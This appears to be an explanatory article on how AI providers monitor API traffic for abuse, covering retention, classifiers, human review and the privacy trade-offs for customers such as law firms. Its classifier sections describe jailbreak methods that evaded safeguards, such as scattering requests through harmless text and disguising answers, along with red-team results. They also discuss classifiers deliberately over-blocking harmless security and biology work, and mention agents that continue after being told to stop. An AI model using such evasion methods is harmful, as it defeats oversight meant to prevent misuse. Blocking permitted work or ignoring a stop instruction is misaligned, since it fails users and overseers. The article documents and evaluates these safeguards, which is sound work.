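# Abuse monitoring of AI API traffic and what it costs in privacy

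## What is abuse monitoring of API traffic?

Abuse monitoring means checking the traffic to and from an AI model for uses that the model's operator forbids. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies that sell access to models check both the requests that businesses send and the answers they get back. Software does most of the checking. Classifiers, which are models that score text or images for signs of a listed harm, run on the traffic as it passes. To check traffic a second time, or to have an employee review it, the company must keep a copy, usually for 30 days. Many businesses send confidential material through these services and would prefer that no copy be kept. The disagreement became public in 2026, when Anthropic made 30-day storage a condition of using its strongest models and OpenAI announced that it would try to do without such storage.

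### The provider, the customer and the person typing

An API, or application programming interface, lets one program send requests to another over a network. The seven-line sample request in OpenAI's March 2023 announcement, *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper*, contains a web address, a secret key that identifies the account to OpenAI, the name of a model, and a question about OpenAI's mission, but nothing that identifies a person.

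The provider is the company that runs the model and sells access to it. The customer is the business or developer that holds the API key, and an end user is anyone who uses a product the customer has built on the model. For example, Snap was an early OpenAI customer with its My AI chatbot. The Snapchat subscribers who typed messages to My AI were end users, who dealt with Snap and didn't need an OpenAI account. The provider doesn't have to be the company that trained the model. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, where it does the monitoring itself and promises customers that OpenAI gets no access to their prompts and outputs.

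A customer's server typically sends all its end users' text under one key, so the provider sees only an account and a stream of text. OpenAI asks customers to add a "safety identifier", a code that stands for one end user. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends creating it by hashing a username or email address, which scrambles it by a fixed rule so that the same input always produces the same code. OpenAI can then tell that two requests came from one person without learning who that is. But the identifier is optional, and it works only as well as the customer's sign-up checks, since a blocked person can get a new code by opening a second account with the customer. Anthropic offers a fuller record, with fields such as country and account status, for an end user or a company to which a customer resells access. Anthropic does not verify what the customer enters, according to its *User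 Profiles*.

OpenRouter, a service that forwards its customers' requests to many providers, warns that requests sent without an end-user identifier all share one identity at the provider, so a block triggered by one end user can affect the whole account. OpenAI gives developers a similar warning about its own checks.

### One request, from arrival to deletion

Suppose a law firm has built a tool on OpenAI's API that summarises contracts, and a lawyer uploads a merger agreement and asks for a summary. The firm is OpenAI's customer and its lawyers are the end users. If the firm had bought the tool from a software company, that company would be the customer, and the firm would deal with OpenAI only through it. The firm's client and the other party to the agreement have no role in the exchange, although the text is about them.

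The request is encrypted while it crosses the internet, and a machine run by or for the provider decrypts it on arrival. For customers who use its American or European addresses, OpenAI has the network company Cloudflare do this inside the chosen region. The encryption protects the merger agreement from eavesdroppers in transit, but not from the provider. Once decrypted, the agreement is readable text on computers that the firm does not control.

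Next, providers scan the traffic with classifiers. OpenAI checks every uploaded image and file for child sexual abuse material, and if the classifier finds a possible match, OpenAI keeps the image for human review, regardless of the customer's privacy terms. Other classifiers score text. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the company builds its classifiers from versions of its Claude model and can run several at once, each set to detect one type of harm. A flag is a classifier's mark that traffic may break the provider's rules, known as its usage policy. Classifiers make mistakes, and a flag on legitimate traffic, such as a merger agreement, is a false positive.

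The model then writes the summary. None of the contract stays in the model itself; Microsoft describes the models it hosts as stateless, meaning they store no prompts or outputs. However, the provider may keep the model's intermediate calculations for a while so that a second question about the same document takes less computation to answer. OpenAI can keep these calculations, encrypted, for up to 24 hours on the machine that made them.

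Classifiers score both the input and the output. If something looks doubtful, OpenAI may hold back the answer while it runs further checks, and if the answer fails them, the lawyer sees no text. Anthropic can also intervene earlier and less visibly by adding instructions to the prompt that steer the model away from, for example, writing malware.

After returning the summary to the firm, the provider normally keeps a copy of the exchange in what OpenAI calls an abuse monitoring log. The log may hold the prompt, the response and data derived from them, such as classifier scores. While the log exists, software can analyze the text again alongside other requests from the same account, and people can read it. On Azure, when the system detects signs of abuse, it may select a sample of the customer's prompts and outputs. AI models review the sample first, and Microsoft employees then examine flagged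 material if necessary.

OpenAI's enterprise privacy page, as captured in July 2026 by the archiving service ConductAtlas, allows authorised employees and specialised outside contractors to access stored API data for engineering support, investigations of possible abuse and legal compliance. Data kept for one purpose can therefore be accessed for others, which is part of what worries a law firm.

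OpenAI deletes API data after 30 days unless the law requires longer storage or OpenAI considers it reasonably necessary to protect its services or someone else from harm. When content is flagged, Anthropic may keep the inputs and outputs for up to two years and the classifier scores for up to seven, according to its *How long do you store my organization’s data?*. For part of 2025, a court order required OpenAI to keep API content indefinitely. That requirement ended on 26 September 2025, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands*.

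Thirty days is the common figure, but companies use it to promise different things. The same Anthropic article commits the company to deleting API content within 30 days, which is a maximum, but doesn't specify how much Anthropic stores in the first place. Anthropic's newer *API and data retention* goes further, saying that the company does not keep conversation content by default, except for its "Covered Models", which it considers capable enough to need a 30-day record. For those models, Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets 30 days as the minimum before automatic deletion.

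### Abuse logs, application state and training

A lawyer who asks whether the provider "keeps our data" could be asking about the abuse monitoring log, files and conversations saved for the firm's own use, or training. The answer for one doesn't determine the answer for the others.

The provider keeps an abuse monitoring log to enforce its rules. Application state is content that a product feature needs, such as an uploaded file, a saved conversation or a batch of jobs waiting in a queue. In training, the developer uses content to adjust a model's internal numbers, and some trace of the text may then persist in a product that other people use, with no deletion date. OpenAI publishes the default for each of its services, and a few examples show how much those defaults can differ.

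| Service used | Abuse monitoring log | Application state | Training without opt-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat Completions (a plain request and answer) | Up to 30 days | None, apart from caches and short-lived audio | No |
| Responses (an interface with more built-in tools) | Up to 30 days | At least 30 days, unless the customer turns storage off | No |
| Uploaded files | Up to 30 days | Until deleted | No |
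| Saved conversations | Until deleted | Until deleted | No |
| Audio transcription | None | None | No |

If the firm's tool uploads the merger agreement as a stored file, the log entry will expire after a month, but the file will stay on OpenAI's servers until someone deletes it or it reaches an expiry date set by the firm. A firm could negotiate an exemption from abuse logging and still have years of contracts in file storage. Two sets of special terms handle this differently. Modified abuse monitoring keeps customer content (the prompts, files and outputs) out of the logs, with rare exceptions, but leaves the storage features available. Under zero data retention (ZDR), the provider stores no customer content after it has answered, again with exceptions. At OpenAI, ZDR also forces the storage setting off for the two request types at the top of the table.

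Since 1 March 2023, OpenAI has not trained on API data unless the customer opts in. Before then, it could use customers' data to improve its models by default. Its announcement of the change also introduced the 30-day retention period, with stricter options for customers who needed them. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote at the time that the company was "open to less on a case-by-case basis", Gizmodo reported.

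In the same announcement, OpenAI said that better automated monitoring had allowed it to stop reviewing customers' applications before launch. This change probably matters more to abuse monitoring than it seemed to then. OpenAI came to rely much more on monitoring traffic, so if it cannot examine an application's traffic, that application has had neither a review before launch nor monitoring afterwards.

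Anthropic also says it has never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission, and it denies that training was a motive for its 2026 retention rule. Customers can fairly question whether to believe a provider on this, but both sides of the dispute state the same terms on training, and the argument has been about the log.

### Why providers want the log and customers do not

Between them, OpenAI and Anthropic look for fraud, cyberattacks, work towards biological weapons, child sexual abuse material and the use of stolen accounts. They also look for AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) that exceed their authority, for example by continuing after the user tells them to stop.

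A provider must examine traffic to enforce rules on it. That alone justifies only scanning each request as it passes, which few customers oppose. Anthropic's real-time classifiers run on all traffic, including that of customers with zero data retention (ZDR). The argument for storing traffic is that some harm does not show in any single request. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) recounts an example that Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and in a later one asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. Security engineers ask each of these questions in ordinary work, but together they may point to an attack. A system that deletes the first conversation before the second begins cannot connect them.

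Monitoring can also protect customers whose accounts are stolen. A thief who has a company's key sends requests that individually look like the company's own. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that such thefts are hard to detect unless someone can monitor the traffic and notice abnormal behaviour. The law firm would be the victim of such a theft, so it could benefit if its provider kept past requests to compare with new ones.

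The firm may still have no right to agree to it. Its duty of confidence is owed to the client, and the provider's good intentions do not discharge that duty. After consulting more than 100 customers, Anthropic accepted that many of them work under strict rules about who may see certain material, such as privileged legal documents, non-public information and drug-safety reports. Customers also told Anthropic that whenever they trust a new company with their data, they have to notify all of their own customers and update contracts. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) likewise says that compulsory retention conflicts with many organisations' security obligations or their commitments to the people they serve. These burdens fall even on firms that have never broken a usage policy. Assurances that staff seldom look at the log do not fully meet the objection, because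 some of these duties depend on who *could* see a document.

Under the older arrangements, the provider gave up the log and shifted part of the monitoring to the customer. OpenAI makes customers with ZDR or modified abuse monitoring responsible for ensuring that their users follow its policies. This is reasonable to ask of a law firm, which knows its lawyers and can discipline them. It is a much weaker safeguard when the customer runs a public app with anonymous sign-ups and knows little more about its users than OpenAI does.

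## How do classifiers decide which requests to flag?

A classifier scores each request and flags it if the score passes a threshold that the provider has chosen. Anthropic has described its classifiers in two papers, one from 2025 on a system called Constitutional Classifiers and one from January 2026 on a successor that needs far less compute. Both mainly concern help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

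The original system in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from a "constitution", a list of the kinds of content the model may and may not produce. Under the rules on chemical weapons, the model may explain the properties of household chemicals but not how to purify restricted ones. A language model wrote sample questions and answers, some allowed and some forbidden. The researchers then used software to translate and paraphrase the samples and to rewrite some in the style of known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. They trained the classifiers on these samples and on harmless text from outside contractors. None of that harmless text came from customer traffic, so a provider can build a working classifier without keeping anyone's prompts.

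### What the classifier reads

The 2025 system used two classifiers. An input classifier read the whole prompt before the model answered. An output classifier read the answer as the model produced it and, at each token (a word or part of a word), estimated whether the full answer would be harmful. If the estimate crossed the threshold, the system cut the answer off. This let the provider send text to the customer immediately instead of waiting for the complete answer, but the customer could receive the beginning of a harmful answer before the cutoff. During testing, a bug also let some testers receive up to 128 more tokens after a flag.

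Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers could evade a pair of classifiers that read prompts and answers separately. Attackers could scatter a request through harmless-looking material, or have the model disguise its answer so that it made sense only beside the prompt. The team replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. They then paid testers to attack both designs, and counted a serious weakness whenever one method got usefully detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Testers found 13 such weaknesses in 695,000 attempts on the old pair and 2 in 226,000 attempts on the exchange classifier, about half the rate. However, the exchange classifier needed 50% more computing power.

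Disguising a request also hurts the attacker, because the model answers less accurately. Claude Opus 4 normally answers 74% of a set of very hard science questions correctly, but under two of the disguises its score fell to 32% and 49%. The gap between those two scores worried the researchers because it suggests that someone could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

The newest version puts a much cheaper check in front. As a model generates text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which it normally uses once and discards. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

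p = σ(w · a + b)

Here *a* is the list of activations at one token, *w* the list of weights, *b* a constant, and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running even the small 4-billion-parameter Gemma as a separate classifier would take around 8 billion. OpenAI also uses activation classifiers for sensitive subjects when serving its GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra models, and these can stop an unsafe answer partway through.

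### From a score to a flag

Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe on scores averaged over 16 tokens and use a running average in operation, so it flags an answer only when the scores stay high. If one odd word could push the score over the threshold, the system would cut off many harmless answers.

The researchers also had to handle conversations that start innocently. A harmful exchange and a harmless one may open with the same sentences, but the training data has only one label for each whole exchange. Ordinary training would push the probe to score the shared opening at about 0.5, although nothing in it is harmful. The researchers changed the training to give the most weight to the tokens with the highest harm scores. The probe can then give the opening a low score without penalty, but it is penalized heavily for a confident false alarm on a harmless exchange.

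The threshold is as much a business decision as a technical one. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for their two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false positives. On single questions from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, they allowed a false-positive rate of up to 5%. On longer WildChat conversations, they allowed the classifiers to add at most half a percentage point. An earlier prototype, which the team had tuned for resistance to attack without such limits, refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.

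Anthropic later set a much more cautious threshold for Fable 5, a model with unusually strong hacking and biology skills that it released in June 2026. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this zone the safety margin. A wider margin catches more disguised attacks, and an attacker who gets slightly past the classifier still reaches only low-risk material.

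For computer security, Anthropic sorts requests into four groups:

| Group | Example | Intended treatment on Fable 5 at its July 2026 relaunch |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, in which a specialist tries to break into a system | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
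| Benign | Debugging, installing patches | Allow, apart from mistakes |

A penetration test differs from an attack because the system's owner has agreed to it, and the text of a request cannot prove that. Better classifiers won't solve this, because they would still only read the text. Anthropic therefore vets security and life-science professionals and offers those it approves the same underlying model with fewer restrictions, under the name Mythos.

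Adjusting a classifier changes both how much misuse it misses and how many harmless requests it flags. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon reported a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, but acknowledged that it would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

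### What a flag sets off

The simplest response to a flagged request is to refuse it. On Azure, if the filter flags a prompt, the customer gets an error and the model never answers. If it flags the output instead, the customer gets an empty or shortened answer with a code that gives the reason. When the filter itself fails or runs too slowly, the request goes through unfiltered with an error note in the response, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*. Microsoft has put availability ahead of complete screening, so a customer who prefers complete screening has to check for the note.

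Another response is to send the request to a weaker model. When Fable 5's classifiers detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered it and Anthropic told the user. Anthropic did the same for suspected distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing one. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) argues that this is much better for the user than a refusal. OpenAI lets users of ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex choose whether to retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

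Rerouting makes false positives less disruptive, so a provider can more easily tolerate many of them. Anthropic said at launch that fewer than 5% of sessions involved a switch. Rob T. Lee, head of research at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told CSO that Fable 5 had sent routine work on incident response and basic forensics to Opus 4.8 in initial tests. Both can be true, because the rate can be higher for people in the affected trades than across all sessions.

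A flag can also trigger a second, more careful check or be recorded for later. These two responses have very different effects on privacy.

### Screening during the request and analysis afterwards

Everything described so far can happen while the provider is handling the request, so the classifier needs the text only for as long as the model does. A provider can therefore screen, and even block, requests from customers with ZDR. Microsoft, for example, says that it stores no prompts or outputs for its content filter.

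The classifier can analyze only what the request contains. Many applications resend the earlier turns of a conversation with each new question, in which case the classifier can analyze all of them. Comparing separate conversations requires stored text, as does testing an improved classifier on past traffic.

A provider can keep some information about a request without keeping its text. For example, it could count how often an account is flagged and delete the prompts that caused the flags. Microsoft's pipeline for Azure combines immediate classification with monitoring of accounts over time.

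The pipeline begins with content classification. Azure's standard filter scores prompts and outputs for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, at four levels from safe to high. Customers can set the level at which it blocks. Optional classifiers check for jailbreak attempts and for known copyrighted text or code. The results determine whether the filter blocks the request, and they also go to the abuse monitoring system.

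The next step is what Microsoft calls abuse pattern capture. Algorithms examine how often a customer's traffic triggers the classifiers, how severe the content is, whether the trend is worsening and whether the behaviour looks intentional. Repeated jailbreak attempts and large volumes of severe content raise the score. Judging the customer rather than each request helps with accuracy, because an honest business that sends thousands of requests will collect a few stray flags, while someone trying to break the safeguards may collect dozens in an hour.

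Next, software reviews the samples, and the monitoring system does not store the text for this step. An employee may review them if the software is not confident enough or is unavailable. Customers with modified abuse monitoring are exempt from employee review and the storage that goes with it, but Microsoft may still run AI models over their prompts and outputs as they pass through. Microsoft warns that detection may be less accurate without human review.

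### Why most flags fall on innocent customers

Even a good classifier flags mostly legitimate requests when abuse is rare. Suppose a provider handles 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are abusive, and its classifier catches 95% of the abuse and wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else. It would flag 95 abusive requests and about 10,000 legitimate ones. These numbers are invented, but Cunningham and colleagues set most of their classifiers to the same 0.1% rate on WildChat.

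If 100 out of 10 million requests are abusive, a classifier might correctly flag 95 of them. If it also flags 0.1% of the legitimate requests, that adds about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than 1 in 100 flagged requests is actually abusive.

Now add a second check that reads only the flagged requests, keeps 90% of the true flags and keeps 1% of the false ones:

| | Abusive | Legitimate | Share that is abusive |
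|---|---|---|---|
| All requests in a day | 100 | 9,999,900 | 0.001% |
| Flagged by the first check | 95 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Still flagged after the second | about 86 | about 100 | 46% |

The second check removes 99% of the false positives but also discards about 9 real cases. To do as well, a single classifier would need a false-positive rate of roughly 1 in 100,000, a hundred times lower than the rate in the example.

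The share of flags that are correct depends more on how rare abuse is than on how good the classifier is. If 1 request in 1,000 were abusive, the same first check would flag 9,500 abusive requests and the same 10,000 or so legitimate ones, so nearly half its flags would be correct. A provider that sells to anonymous developers and one that sells only to hospitals could run identical software and get very different results.

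The effect on privacy depends on what happens to those 10,000 legitimate requests once they are flagged. If a flag only blocks or reroutes a request, the customer's task is interrupted but nobody reads the text. If the flag copies the text into a queue for staff, almost everything in that queue comes from innocent customers. The second check shrinks the queue to about 186 requests a day, but more than half of those are still innocent.

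If the law firm from the earlier example sends 200 contracts a day, it sends 6,000 in 30 days. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it should expect about six of those to be wrongly flagged. The firm cannot promise its clients that their documents will never be flagged, so it can only ask what happens after a flag.

False positives are more common in some subjects than in others. Sharma and colleagues found that they rose more noticeably on chemistry questions than on general traffic, and the later probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. A firm that advises chemical manufacturers could have many requests flagged, while one that handles property leases might have none. Businesses with the most sensitive technical material are therefore among the most likely to have it flagged.

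The example also assumes that the second check is good at correcting the first, which fails if both make the same mistakes. A second check helps most when it works from different evidence. Cunningham and colleagues tested this on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks. The probe's scores were less closely correlated with those of a separate classifier than the scores of two separate classifiers were with each other. Combining the probe with a separate classifier also let fewer attacks through than combining the two classifiers.

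OpenAI has also used a two-step design, which Cunningham and colleagues contrast with their own. A fast classifier first detects whether a conversation concerns biology at all, and a slower one then checks the biology conversations for danger. A biology company's ordinary work therefore routinely goes to the second check.

### Measured results, 2025 and 2026

Anthropic invited outsiders to break the 2025 prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly all questions in a field. An estimated 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours on ten forbidden questions, and nobody got all ten answered with one method. But this prototype refused 44% of ordinary traffic, so the result is weak evidence of how well a usable product would resist jailbreaks.

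Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version for chemical weapons. It cut the success rate of computer-generated attacks from 86% to 4.4% and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. On 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, a statistically insignificant increase.

Anthropic put a system of this kind online for a week in February 2025, and this time it failed. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the blog post that accompanied the paper, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to break it. The system held for five days, but then four participants got it to answer all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. An automatic grader told participants when an answer was good enough, which is help a real attacker lacks, but a real attacker could keep going for longer than a week.

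The 2026 successor is a cascade in which the probe scores every exchange and a stronger classifier scores only those the probe flags. The system refuses a flagged exchange if the weighted sum of the two scores, with 0.55 on the probe and 0.45 on the classifier, is too high. Cunningham and colleagues compared the cascade with its predecessors.

| System | Computing cost (older pair = 100) | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 attack attempts | Production traffic refused |
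|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe plus classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is that classifiers now need less computation. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that screening adds roughly 1% to the computation for traffic to Claude Opus 4. At that level, computation is no longer much of a reason to leave any customer's traffic unscreened.

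The refusal rate comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, beginning on 1 December 2025. The system ran in shadow mode, scoring requests without acting on them. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the stronger classifier, and the system would have refused 0.05%. For 10 million requests, that would mean 550,000 second checks and 5,000 refusals. Software does every second check during the request, so a loose first threshold in this system doesn't expose any requests to staff.

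Anthropic describes the final system's 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system. That comparison uses the 0.38% rate from 2025, which came from a small sample and a different set of rules. The newer paper's own version of the old design refused 0.073%, which makes the drop about a third. Two of the intermediate designs refused less than the final one. The 0.05% includes all requests the system would have refused, rightly or wrongly, but abuse is so rare that most of them were probably harmless.

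The evidence on attacks is encouraging but thin. In an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts on the final system, testers found one serious weakness and no universal jailbreak. At the previous design's rate, they would have found fewer than two serious weaknesses in that many attempts, so finding one does not show that the probe made the system safer. Paid testers found no universal jailbreak in the previous design either, but experts working outside the programme later found some, using automated tools and considerable effort. Such testing can therefore show that an attack takes a lot of effort to find, but it can't rule one out.

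### Wider rules on Fable, and more false positives

Fable 5 is a better guide to what customers will experience, because its classifiers cover far more than weapons. Its launch figure of under 5% of sessions looks much higher than 0.05% of requests partly because a session can contain many requests, and partly because the Fable rules were much broader. Anthropic knowingly launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked so that it could release it weeks or months earlier for everyone else.

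Anthropic then narrowed the rules for its biology classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published in August, describes how the company rewrote the classifier's constitution to spell out harmless uses, consulted experts, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related switches to a weaker model fell by about 85%. People could now ask about lab results or symptoms without being switched. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, which by then was Opus 5.

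Anthropic says that the cybersecurity safeguards on its next model, Fable 5.1, "block 60% fewer false positives than before". Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* acknowledges that part of this comes from a rule change that lets the model search for software vulnerabilities, though not write code to exploit them. Allowing requests that used to be blocked helps customers, but it does not mean that the classifier has become better at telling good requests from bad. The same announcement also reports about 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which is a different measure because it would include correct interventions. Anthropic gives no starting rate for either measure, so customers cannot work out how many interruptions to expect. It also says that Fable 5.1's classifiers are still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

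### What providers leave out

A business has little information for estimating how often a provider will wrongly flag its material. Microsoft's descriptions of the Azure pipeline include no error rates. Anthropic's figures are averages over broad traffic, with no separate figures for individual industries or for API customers. None of these accounts includes the rate of abuse or the share of flags on live API traffic that are correct, so outsiders cannot redo the calculation above with real values.

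There is a security argument for withholding some of this information. Sharma and colleagues say they left out certain details to protect the system, and an attacker could certainly use exact thresholds. It is harder to see how an attacker would benefit from knowing that, say, 2% of flags on legal documents were correct.

Providers may also not know whether a flag was right. To find out, a person or another system has to examine the flagged text more carefully than the classifier did. One reason Anthropic gave for keeping traffic to its strongest models for 30 days was that the stored data would help it identify and reduce false positives. Cunningham and colleagues likewise suggest that training data closer to real traffic could produce better classifiers. If a customer insists on zero data retention (ZDR), the provider still screens its requests but doesn't store them, which makes it harder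 for the provider to discover that it has been flagging that customer's legitimate work.

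## When does a person read a customer's prompts, and what follows?

When checking for misuse, a provider's staff normally read API traffic only after software has flagged it. They decide whether the flag was right, and if it was, the provider may warn the customer or cut off its access. Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI differ in who reads the traffic and in how much the customer can find out about the review.

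### Microsoft's access rules

In November 2024, Microsoft added AI review to its description of Azure's abuse monitoring. Employees now handle the cases that the software cannot.

Microsoft keeps each customer's stored text logically separate, and its reviewers can retrieve that text only one request at a time, using the request's ID. They work on specially secured computers and need a team manager's approval, which Microsoft grants only when the need arises.

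If a classifier flags one of the law firm's merger agreements and the language model cannot tell whether it is abuse, an employee could open that request but could not search the stored prompts for other deals. However, reviewers may also open prompts that are part of a suspicious pattern of use, so if enough of the firm's requests were flagged, they could read its ordinary documents as well.

For models deployed in the European Economic Area, the reviewers are Microsoft employees located there, and Microsoft stores the text in the region the customer chose. This helps a firm that has promised to keep client papers in Europe, but not one that has promised to show them to nobody. Microsoft's preview models may have different rules, including on abuse monitoring.

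Customers with modified abuse monitoring can check their exemption in the Azure portal, where the "ContentLogging" setting appears as "false" once Microsoft has turned the storage off. The check confirms how Microsoft has configured the account, so it can show whether someone forgot to apply the exemption.

### Anthropic's access record

According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, no Anthropic employee can by default read stored conversations with the models that carry a 30-day retention requirement. A small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag. Anthropic records every access in a log that the reviewers cannot alter or suppress.

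An internal log mainly helps Anthropic supervise its own staff, but some customers can also get a record of when employees view their content. Anthropic's *Access Transparency* describes a feed with an entry for each viewing. Each entry gives the time, the team, the message ID and the reason, which is either a safety investigation or an incident affecting the customer. The entry does not name the employee.

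If the law firm has saved the message IDs returned with each answer, it can match an entry to a particular contract and tell the client that somebody read it. The entry can take up to two business days to arrive, so the firm finds out too late to object. Anthropic says explicitly that the feed records access but does not restrict it.

Anthropic is also testing a signed, append-only log that customers can verify on their own machines. With such a log, customers can detect whether someone has removed or changed an entry, but not whether a viewing was never logged. They still rely on Anthropic to have set up its internal tools to log every viewing.

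An empty feed means that no person at Anthropic has viewed the content the feed covers. Classifiers may still have processed all of it, since automated scans create no entries. The feed covers ordinary API requests and programming sessions in Claude Code, but not stored files, batch jobs or the Claude apps that office staff use. Customers who reach Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry do not get the feed. Other customers have to ask for it, and Anthropic decides who is eligible.

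Anthropic sometimes keeps content past its normal deletion date, usually after a reviewer has confirmed something severely harmful. This creates an entry too, even if software made the decision. Some customers encrypt their stored data with a key they control and can withdraw. Anthropic re-encrypts preserved content with a different key, so a customer under investigation cannot destroy the evidence by withdrawing their own.

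### OpenAI's outside moderators

In a list updated in July, OpenAI (2026) names two sub-processors (outside companies that handle customer data on a provider's behalf) that moderate API content. TaskUs operates in the Philippines, and Accenture in the United States, Canada and the Philippines. A third, Cinder Technologies, supplies the review platform from the United States, though not for customers with zero data retention (ZDR).

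These companies receive only samples of the content that OpenAI's models have flagged. The platform keeps the samples for as long as the review lasts. OpenAI requires its suppliers to run background checks, where the law allows, on staff who will handle its data. Suppliers must also train these staff in security and privacy every year and bind them to confidentiality.

OpenAI's business contract permits it to use customer content to enforce its policies and prevent abuse. OpenAI allows staff and service providers to read consumers' chats for these reasons and also to improve its models.

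OpenAI handles location differently from Microsoft. A customer who wants data stored outside the United States must first get approval for zero data retention or modified abuse monitoring, under which hardly any of its content reaches a reviewer in any country. Suspected child sexual abuse images are one exception. OpenAI can also withdraw these terms from a customer for particular models, after written notice, if it needs to investigate or prevent severe harm. Its staff may then read that customer's flagged content.

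### Why providers still use people

In the last section's invented example, two automated checks left 186 flagged requests a day, about 100 of them innocent. A provider that suspended every customer behind those requests would punish more innocent customers than guilty ones. At two minutes each, one person could read all 186 in a little over six hours. Reading the roughly 10,000 requests that the first classifier flagged would take about 340 hours of work a day. This is a good reason to have software filter requests first and people read only those that remain.

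People also check the software. In a report on its European consumer services in 2024, OpenAI said that human raters periodically reviewed its automated systems' outputs to find where the classifiers performed badly. It also said that trained agents typically identified violations that could lead to account closure through manual review, and that internal experts regularly checked the agents' work. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) is less specific, stating that its team "may review flagged content to determine appropriate actions". That wording could describe a system in which people make fewer decisions, but it does not establish that they do.

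Microsoft warns that detection "may be less accurate" without human review but gives no figure, so a customer cannot tell how much accuracy it would lose, or whether the errors would be mostly missed abuse or mostly false accusations.

Microsoft tells customers with modified abuse monitoring to be ready to answer its notices to avoid an interruption. If automated checks find signs of severe or repeated abuse, Microsoft may limit the customer's access, and it may ask the customer to accept human review again to reduce the risk of further limits. A law firm that opted out because it had no right to show Microsoft its clients' papers can hardly accept. It has also given up a human review that might have cleared a wrongly flagged contract.

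### What can go wrong when someone reads

A merger agreement often states a price that is not yet public, and anyone who reads it could trade on that information or pass it on. Microsoft's rules make it hard for an employee to go looking for such a document, and Anthropic's log makes it hard to hide having opened one. Neither can stop an authorised reader from remembering what they read. If the reader misuses it, a log may help to identify them, but only after the information has been used or disclosed.

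Using contractors increases the number of people who may see a customer's prompts. Contractors' staff work for another employer, often in another country, and OpenAI depends on that employer to screen and supervise them. Confidentiality agreements let someone sue a reviewer who leaks, but that does little to help a client whose deal has collapsed. The chance that a moderator in Manila or Toronto will see a given contract the law firm submits may be tiny, but the firm still has to account for it.

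Reviewers can also make honest mistakes. A Microsoft reviewer reads the customer's text and confirms or corrects the software's judgement under predefined guidelines. But the text often omits the facts that make specialist work legitimate, such as the owner's consent to a penetration test. A lawyer may have pasted in malicious code because it is evidence in a client's case. A reviewer without training in the field may not realise that such an explanation is possible.

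*Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a complaint on OpenAI's developer forum, describes a case of this kind, although it concerns ChatGPT and not the API. A recruiter for cybersecurity jobs reports losing an account after pasting in résumés to screen candidates for jobs in offensive security, where staff attack systems with permission. OpenAI rejected the appeal with a standard message, and the recruiter doubted that a person had read the appeal. This is only the recruiter's account, and the false positive is a guess, but software or a hurried moderator could plausibly mistake a stack of such résumés for an interest in hacking.

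Privacy controls can make reviewers' judgement worse, because a reviewer who can open only one request, or who receives only a sample, has less context than one who can read the whole project. Providers could improve that judgement by showing reviewers more of the customer's material, which customers want to avoid, or they could ask the customer about it instead.

### Warnings, suspensions and appeals

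Once Microsoft has confirmed enough abusive behaviour to pass a threshold, it notifies the customer by email. Except in severe or recurring cases, the customer can usually explain what happened, or stop the abuse and take steps to prevent it from recurring. If the customer does neither, Microsoft may suspend or end the customer's access.

For the law firm with malicious code in its files, an explanation would probably be enough. Writing one could be awkward, because the firm would have to tell Microsoft something about the client's case to justify what it sent.

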